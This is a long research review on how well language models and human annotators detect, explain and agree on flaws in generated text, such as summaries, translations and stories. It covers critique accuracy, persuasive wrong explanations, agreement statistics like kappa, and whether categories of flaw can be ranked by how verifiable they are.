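A written critique can be more precise than an underlined span. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a summary that says the police ordered Amazon to cease operations, when in the source the police let Philips continue. Underlining the phrase doesn't show whether the company, the police or the order is wrong, but a written critique can.

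Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested four large models on describing every inconsistency between a summary and its source. The best F1 was 0.67, and the models have since been replaced. A typical mistake was flagging details missing from the summary, although the instructions covered only what the summary stated. Another was failing to flag true claims that the source didn't contain, much as GPT-5 did with VeriGray's out-dependent sentences.

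If a model calls the missing library sale an inconsistency, the reader can confirm that the sale is missing and may also accept the incorrect label. A model that accepts a true but unsupported claim writes no critique, so the reader has nothing to check.

The score also leaves out the hardest cases, 181 examples that Peisakhovsky and colleagues removed because annotators couldn't determine whether an error suggested by a model was real. The benchmark therefore gives little evidence of how models handle possible errors that people can't confirm or rule out.

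Finding an error and explaining it are separate skills. In *SummExecEdit* (2024), the best model scored only 0.49 out of 1 when it had to do both, and some models that detected errors well explained them badly. For *Intent-Aware Schema Generation And Refinement For Literature Review Tables* (2025), one researcher read 25 critiques that a model had written of its own plans for tables comparing scientific papers. Six were so generic that they could have applied to almost any table, five contained reasoning that proved flawed on a close reading, and five contained factual errors. Generic advice such as "add more context" is harder to reject than a factual error, because it is rarely false and a reader can't check it by looking it up.

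*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compares models' reviews of scientific papers with human reviews. Every model listed writing quality as a weakness less often than the humans did, by 5 to 12 percentage points, and several praised it more often. This could mean that the models overlook bad writing or tolerate it more. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations without a shared standard for good writing.

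Severity also affects how well models find flaws, but not consistently. In *PRISM* (2026), another study of automated paper reviewers, one system found fewer critical flaws than human reviewers but more minor ones. Another system, Reviewer2, had the highest recall for both kinds and found 59 to 68 percent of the critical flaws, depending on the conference.

Some models fail by approving a flawed text outright, which gives the writer no help in finding the flaws. For *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), researchers damaged stories by deleting or swapping parts, or by translating passages into another language and back. They told models to answer "The text is perfect as-is" if they found no problem. The models often gave this answer for damaged stories, and smaller models did so more than larger ones. The score was the share of "perfect" verdicts that went to undamaged stories, so it also depends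 on how many damaged stories were in the test.

### Explanations that persuade people wrongly

Wrong critiques would do little harm if people always rejected them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people do, using a fact-checking assistant at Google DeepMind. Hired raters judged whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. The comparison below covers 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. It was right on only 60 percent of them, so raters had good reason to be careful.

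| What raters saw | Their accuracy when the assistant was right | Their accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no assistance |

The full explanation helped most when it was right and was among the most harmful when it was wrong. Quoted evidence alone helped in the first case and did no detectable harm in the second. Warnings that the information could be misleading did not prevent the harm. Raters who saw two explanations arguing for opposite verdicts did not rely too much on the assistant, but they didn't benefit from it either.

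In a later round, when raters had more practice, showing them only the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing the assistant's full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate overall. The assistant can also reach a wrong verdict from good evidence, so raters may have reached the right answer from quotations that it had misread.

The assistant judged facts, so the experiment doesn't test critiques of tone or emphasis. The result suggests that those would be harder to make safe, because a designer couldn't replace the model's opinion with a quotation. Showing the word "heartbreaking" without a verdict, for example, would give readers nothing they hadn't already seen.

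A second experiment, reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), supports part of this account. People answered 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's output raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and had no significant effect when it was wrong. They adopted the model's wrong answers more than half the time, but since their accuracy didn't fall significantly, many of them would probably have been wrong anyway.

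*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), which reviews such experiments, warns that tired annotators start to agree passively. It proposes rewarding them for catching errors in a model's output. An evaluator could adapt this by mixing false critiques with the real ones and counting how many of the false ones annotators accept. That would work for critiques of vote counts and dates, but for tone the evaluator would first need a critique that everybody agrees is false.

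### Models and skilled annotators on the same texts

*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with skilled annotators on three tasks. The first was marking errors in short reports about weather, phones and football matches, which models had written from structured data. The second was marking translation errors, and the third was marking propaganda techniques, such as emotionally loaded language, in news articles. The table gives the best F1 any model reached against the human marks, with partial credit for partly overlapping spans.

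| Task | Human annotators | Categories | Best F1, any category | Best F1, same category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from data | Crowd workers who passed a test | 6 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Translation | Professional translators | 2 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Propaganda | Experts | 18 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

On the reports, the strongest models agreed with crowd workers about as well as the crowd workers agreed with each other. Agreement on propaganda was much lower. This may be partly because propaganda had three times as many categories as the reports, since the gap is much smaller when the category doesn't have to match. Propaganda is also harder to verify, because a report can be checked against its data while "loaded" language depends on the reader, but the difference in categories makes it hard to tell how much this contributed.

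In a manual check, however, the models did about equally well on both tasks. Kasner and colleagues judged 108 model annotations from each task without knowing which model had produced them. They considered 52 of the annotations on reports (48 percent) and 55 of those on propaganda (51 percent) fully correct. But only one researcher judged each annotation, and a second might have disagreed more often on propaganda than on reports.

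The researchers then judged 108 of the crowd workers' annotations on the reports and found 45 percent fully correct. The human annotations were therefore a poor standard for scoring the models. Even the model annotations that the researchers accepted had a character overlap of only 24 percent with human annotations of the same category.

The models also gave a reason for each annotation, and about half of the reasons were correct. One reason was that the data contained no wind speeds, which a reader can disprove by looking at the data. A model also marked the phrase "long-lasting usage" as a factual error, but checking this requires deciding how long a phone battery should last. Sometimes a model marked a passage as wrong and gave as its reason that the passage agreed with the data.

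Kasner and colleagues note that span marking is poorly suited to omissions and overall style. This limit applies to both people and models, so the comparison leaves out two of the kinds of flaw that are hardest to verify.

### Rare flaws and unverifiable flaws

*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, the October 2026 study by Apple researchers, has a much finer list of categories and compares professional annotators with Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open models. The peak F1 between humans was 0.51 on the first test set but only 0.36 on the second, which covers 70 language pairs. The models did especially badly on rare categories, and all four scored zero for untranslated text and for currency formats on the first set. The researchers suggest that the models may have seen too few examples of such errors in training.

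Several of these rare errors are easy to verify. For example, anyone who knows the target language can recognize an untranslated sentence. The table lists some of the categories from the second set, most frequent first.

| Category | F1 between humans | F1 between models and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 0.29 | 0.12–0.30 |
| Awkward style | 0.13 | 0.03–0.07 |
| Omission | 0.24 | 0.02–0.20 |
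| Punctuation | 0.18 | 0.02–0.05 |
| Currency format | 0.23 | 0.04–0.12 |
| Date format | 0.25 | 0.08–0.13 |
| Time format | 0.22 | 0.05–0.07 |

Rarity alone doesn't explain the scores, because they don't fall steadily down the table. All four models scored higher on date formats, which are rare and follow rules, than on awkward style, which is common and largely a matter of taste. Humans also agreed almost twice as well on date formats.

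Results on the first test set partly contradict this. Humans agreed less on date formats (0.10) than on awkward style (0.19), and two of the four models also scored lower on date formats. Scores for the rarest categories can be based on a handful of passages, so one or two errors could change them a lot.

Neither explanation fits punctuation errors, which are fairly common and mostly governed by rules, yet no model scored above 0.05 on them in the second set. The models may miss them because they are minor, since the models also had more trouble with minor errors than with major ones.

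The clearest case comes from a third data set, in which annotators scored translations into Egyptian Arabic. About 60 percent of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead, and the instructions said to score those zero. Human annotators did so with an alpha above 0.90, but the models gave them high scores because the translations were otherwise accurate. The models failed even though the error was common in the test and easy for people to verify. It may have been rare in their training, so "rare" can refer to either the test or the training.

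A detector's F1 is also lower when a flaw is rare, even if the detector recognizes the flaw just as well. Suppose that, in a set of 10,000 sentences, a detector finds 80 percent of the faulty ones and wrongly marks 1 percent of the good ones.

| Faulty sentences | Correctly marked | Wrongly marked | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 90 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 8 | 100 | 0.14 |

The detector is equally capable in both rows, but its false alarms barely matter when there are 800 correct marks and far outnumber the correct marks when there are only 8. A near-zero F1 on a rare category is therefore weak evidence that a model can't recognize the error.

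To separate rarity from verifiability, researchers would have to vary one while holding the other fixed. They could put wrong date formats in 1 percent of one set of texts and 20 percent of another, then compare the share that a model finds in each. They could also test equal numbers of wrong date formats and awkward phrases. To control for training, they could train a small open model on equal numbers of examples of each. People would have to review every flaw the model marks, because the original annotators miss so much. Awkward phrases have no agreed answer, so researchers would have to score each mark by the share of a panel that accepts it.

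Planting errors would be the easiest way to get equal numbers of each kind, but natural errors may be harder to find. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used a model to insert contradictions into scientific papers and tested automated reviewers on them. Human raters judged that 34 percent of a sample of 50 insertions didn't flow with the surrounding sentences, and all the reviewers did worse on real mistakes than on planted ones. Collecting natural errors would avoid this problem but take much more work. If one sentence in 1,000 contains a wrong date format, annotators would have to read about 200,000 sentences to collect 200 examples, even if they never missed one.

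## Whether the categories form a single order

Anyone planning an evaluation would like a list of flaws that runs from those anybody can prove to those nobody can. A developer could then give the top of the list to a program or to cheap annotators, pay experts for the middle, and report the bottom as opinion. The argument that such a list exists has three steps:

1. Each category of flaw has one standard of comparison, such as the source or the world.
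2. The standard determines how decisively people can settle a dispute about the flaw.
3. Ranking the standards therefore ranks the categories.

Published practice gives this some support. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form for recording how an evaluation was run, includes a question about what evaluators compared each text with, and separates criteria of correctness from criteria of goodness. Annotator agreement at the extremes also supports it. Annotators who compared short Arabic answers with verified references almost always agreed, while three copy-editors who judged whether texts were "slop" agreed about as much as they would have by guessing.

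### Categories with more than one standard

In FRANK, Pagnoni and colleagues use a single discourse link category for both causes, which an annotator can check against the source, and relations such as background, which depend on what a sentence does for the reader.

The "references" category in HaluQuestQA is even more mixed. In *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering*, Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) use it for examples and analogies as well as web links. One expert used it to object to an answer that placed many spam call centres in Indian cities with corrupt politicians. The expert found the example controversial and likely to stir up readers' emotions, which is mainly a complaint about tone.

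Some kinds of plot hole are easier to verify than others. Ahuja and colleagues list the usual kinds as broken continuity, out-of-character behaviour, historical mistakes, impossible events and unresolved storylines. Readers can look up a historical mistake, but a reader who complains of an unresolved storyline may simply dislike open endings. The researchers treat out-of-character behaviour and impossible events as breaks in continuity, because both contradict something the story has established. This leaves fewer categories, but readers can still disagree about what a character would do.

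Splitting the mixed categories often solves the problem. Dead links and unhelpful analogies, for example, can easily go into separate categories. Splitting fails when a single objection depends on two standards. Belz and colleagues class semantic correctness as something evaluators can judge from the text alone, yet their definition covers logic, common-sense knowledge of the world and the right order of events. A reader needs both the text and some knowledge of trees to object to the branches that bloom in an October story. Judging the missing library sale likewise requires the summary, the source and some idea of the reader. When a dispute involves several standards, its difficulty depends on whichever standard is hardest to apply.

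### One standard, different outcomes

Two claims can be checked against the same standard and still differ in how decisively they can be settled. The source settles whether the vote was 8 to 3, but not whether "nearly halved" is a fair description. Belz and colleagues point out that evaluators who compare meanings need instructions on how close two synonyms must be and whether a change of tense matters. Evaluators comparing two vote counts don't need such instructions.

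The range is wider among criteria that evaluators judge from the text alone. Belz and colleagues include grammaticality, fluency and formality in this group, though neither end of the formality scale is better in general. They class internal consistency, like fluency, as a matter of goodness, although a contradiction is easier to prove than many grammatical mistakes. Their classification makes sense if evaluators are rating how consistent a whole text is, but an annotator who reports one contradiction only has to show that two statements conflict.

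How verifiable a flaw is also depends on how it is measured. Belz and colleagues treat objectivity, meaning that repeated measurements give roughly the same result, as a property of the evaluation rather than the criterion. They describe one study that used multiple-choice questions to test whether people understood medical texts, and another that had people rate the clarity of explanations from 1 to 7. Both studies concern understanding, but two markers can't disagree about a multiple-choice score, only about whether the questions were the right ones.

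The size of the unit being judged also affects how verifiable a flaw is. Goyal and colleagues found that annotators agreed far more about coherence errors in single sentences than about the coherence of whole summaries.

The task determines whether a mismatch between a text and the standard it is checked against counts as an error. For example, a hotel blurb may say "a local gem" without support, but a news summary may not. Checkers know from the standard where to look, but how they resolve a dispute also depends on how precise the claim is and which rules they have accepted.

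### Easy to prove, easy to miss

Even if somebody sorted the categories perfectly, ranking them would require a measure, and decisiveness, expertise and ease of detection produce different orders.

A self-contradiction is among the easiest flaws to prove, even without training, but also among the easiest to miss, as readers of the invented legal documents in *LegalWiz* showed.

Unintroduced characters are relatively easy to spot, but whether a name needs an introduction depends on the reader. In the study by Goyal and colleagues, a single crowd worker found 71 percent of the unintroduced characters that two others had marked, compared with 36 percent of abrupt scene changes and 17 percent of missing events.

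The need for expertise follows neither pattern. Only a specialist was able to suspect that "BVI" had been expanded incorrectly, though a textbook could confirm the error. Scientists overlooked invented page numbers that anyone could disprove. The word "heartbreaking" is hard to overlook and readers need no training to dislike it, but they may never agree about it.

An evaluator could combine the three measures into one score, but the weights would depend on the purpose. A developer who wants clean labels for training a detector would give decisiveness the most weight. An editor briefing a second reader might put self-contradictions first because the first reader has probably missed them.

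### Why agreement scores can't be lined up

Sorting the flaws by published agreement scores would not rank them correctly, even by decisiveness alone, because the scores also depend on how often errors occur.

In the opening calculation, two annotators each marked 10 of 100 sentences and shared 6 of the marks, for a raw agreement of 0.92 and a kappa of 0.56. Suppose two other annotators each mark 50 of 100 sentences and share 46. They also disagree about eight sentences, so their raw agreement is 0.92 as well. But chance agreement is now only 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, which gives

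kappa = (0.92 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.84

Feinstein and Cicchetti described this effect in 1990. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) gives an example in which two pairs of raters each agree on 85 of 100 cases. Kappa is 0.70 for the pair that uses both answers about equally and 0.32 for the pair that mostly gives one answer. A third pair agrees on 90 cases but has a kappa of −0.05, because all 90 agreements are on the same answer.

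Other scores put the two pairs of annotators in a different order.

| | 10 marks each, 6 shared | 50 marks each, 46 shared |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Kappa | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| AC1 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Share of one annotator's marks that the other also made | 0.60 | 0.92 |

For the first pair, AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, while kappa uses 0.82. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend the B-statistic, which Bangdiwala devised, and it is also higher for the first pair (0.91 to 0.85). The ranking therefore depends partly on which score the researcher chooses.

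Kappa reflects a real difference here, since the last row shows that the first pair agreed less about which sentences were faulty. But it is a mistake to attribute that difference to the type of flaw, because a flaw's rarity can lower kappa even if the annotators are equally skilled. Suppose two annotators each mark 80 percent of the faulty sentences and 2 percent of the good ones, independently of each other. If half of the sentences are faulty, their raw agreement is 0.82 and their kappa is 0.63. If 1 percent are faulty, raw agreement rises to 0.96 but kappa falls to 0.22, because most of their marks are now false alarms, which they rarely share.

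Ramprasad and colleagues had pairs of experts mark the summary sentences that were inconsistent with the source. Their data show both the effect and its limits. The last column follows from the other two.

| Source | Raw agreement | Kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Legal bills | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Medical articles | 0.93 | 0.11 | 0.92 |

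The researchers attribute the low kappas mainly to the rarity of errors. That explanation fits the medical summaries, in which only about 4 percent of sentences were inconsistent, but not the legal ones. Chance agreement was almost the same for bills as for news, so the two lawyers must have marked different sentences. They may have missed more errors because the bills were about three times as long as the news articles, or they may have had different standards. The same check against the same kind of standard gave a kappa of 0.65 in one field and 0.17 in another.

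Changing the unit of comparison doesn't consistently raise or lower agreement. When Ramprasad and colleagues compared verdicts on whole summaries instead of sentences, kappa fell from 0.65 to 0.56 for news but rose from 0.17 to 0.37 for bills. If two lawyers each object to a different sentence in the same summary, they disagree on two sentences but agree that the summary is flawed.

Training and span boundaries also differ between studies. SNaC's designers agreed with each other far more than the crowd workers they trained did, and merging overlapping marks raised some agreement scores. Boundaries can't affect all categories equally, because some flaws take up more text. In HaluQuestQA, 13 percent of marks for factual errors covered more than one sentence, compared with 38 percent of marks for references.

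Agreement scores also depend on how partial agreement is counted. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which evaluates machine-extracted legal reasoning, reports a kappa of 0.64 for legal language when the penalty grows in proportion to the distance between two ratings, and 0.74 for the same ratings when it grows with the square of the distance. *Measuring agreement among several raters* recommends checking each category's kappa, since an overall figure can hide a category with high raw agreement and low kappa.

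The annotators are changing too. Yang and colleagues found that 46 percent of the text-generation papers they examined from 2025 used models as judges and 43 percent used people. Only 16 percent checked the models against people. Model judges followed human opinion on overall quality but did poorly on narrower criteria such as fluency. If a table mixed their scores with human ones, differences in the scores would reflect who judged the text as much as the type of flaw.

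James therefore advises reading an agreement score as evidence about one task and its data. Missed errors alone can produce a low score, so even perfectly matched studies would provide little evidence about decisiveness unless the other annotators saw each mark.

### Ranking claims of error

A defender of the ranking can rank individual claims of error instead of categories. Each claim states that a particular passage is wrong for a particular reason, and its rank depends on what people would need to settle it.

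An example from Ramprasad and colleagues shows why an annotator's reason for choosing a label matters. A summary reported that a book by "Jeffrey Silberman" had won a prize for the best book in the English language. One annotator labelled the sentence a distortion of the source article because the phrase about English was a stretch. The other labelled it an addition because the article didn't give Silberman's first name. They chose conflicting categories, but both reasons could be right. Searching the article is enough to check the claim about the name, while checking the claim about English also requires deciding what the article implies.

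In another of their examples, an annotator objected that the source didn't mention the year Loretta Lynch was nominated as attorney general. The source text printed beside the objection gives the year, so readers can immediately see that the objection is wrong.

The library summary shows how the ranking would work. Each claim of error has its own list of requirements:

- "Only four" conflicts with the eight votes in the sentence before: the summary.
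- The vote was not 8 to 3: the summary and the source.
- The summary reverses cause and effect: the summary, the source and a rule about quoted opinions.
- The summary should mention the sale: the summary, the source and an agreed idea of the reader.
- Some countries permit asbestos: the summary and the law of one such country.

One claim ranks above another if checking the lower claim takes everything that checking the higher one takes, and something more. The conflict between eight and four therefore ranks above the other four claims, and the wrong vote ranks above both the reversed cause and the missing sale. The rule doesn't rank the reversed cause against the missing sale, or the vote against the law on asbestos, so the order is only partial. Leaving the vote and the asbestos claim unranked isn't a problem, because a checker can settle both.

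The method is slower than underlining words because annotators have to write down their reasons. They can disagree about what a claim requires. One might think that "nearly halved" needs only the attendance figures, while another thinks it needs an agreed limit for "nearly". A claim's rank also depends on the rules in use, so a news desk's ban on emotional language would move "heartbreaking" up the order.

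The categories remain a useful guide to what checking a typical claim will require. The table groups them by standard, but the row order is not a ranking. The detection entries are rough because the studies behind them used different texts and readers.

| Flaw, with library example | Standard | Decisive check | Expertise | Detection | What remains disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction of the source (8 to 3) | Source | Compare the two passages | Rarely needed | Often missed | Which statements the source itself asserts |
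| Loose paraphrase ("nearly halved") | Source and a convention | Only once there is an agreed limit | Rarely needed | Requires comparing the figures | How loose is too loose |
| Wrong discourse link (falling visits cause shorter hours) | Source | Compare the links, if the text states them | Rarely needed | Hard if the wrong link is plausible | Implied links and quoted opinions |
| Unsupported addition (asbestos ban) | Source | One passage refutes the charge; confirming it takes the whole source | Depends on the source | Harder in long sources | How much background knowledge to allow |
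| False claim about the world (asbestos ban) | World | Look it up, if evidence exists | Often needed to suspect the error | Hard for outsiders | Vague terms and conflicting evidence |
| Faulty citation (none) | Cited page | Open the page and read it | Needed mainly to judge authority | Easy for dead links, harder for weak support | Whether the page is a good authority |
| Self-contradiction (eight, then four) | Text itself | Compare the two statements | Rarely needed | Hard when they are far apart | Deliberate conflicts and changes of mind |
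| Unclear pronoun (none) | Text itself | Look back for the person meant | None | Hard for people who know the source | Whether the context is clear enough |
| Missing event or introduction (none) | Text and reader | Only for whether it is missing | None | Easy for names, hard for events | What the reader can fill in |
| Omission (the sale) | Text, source and purpose | Only for whether it is missing | Often helpful | Hard, with no faulty words to notice | Whether the reader needed it |
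| Irrelevant or excessive detail (arguably the asbestos sentence) | Question or purpose | None, though off-topic remarks are usually clear | Sometimes helpful | Excess is harder to spot than digression | How much detail is enough |
| Tone and style ("heartbreaking") | Reader or house rules | Only where a rule exists | Shared standards within a profession | Easy for striking words | Taste |
| Poor overall quality (no single example) | Reader | None | Helps with content | No single place to look | How to weigh the qualities |

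The asbestos sentence appears in several rows because it could be wrong in several ways. An editor needs to prove only one of them to remove the sentence from a news summary, and can choose whichever is quickest to check. If the source is a three-sentence news item, the quickest check is to read it. If the source were a 300-page report, it would be quicker to look up the law in one country that still permits asbestos.
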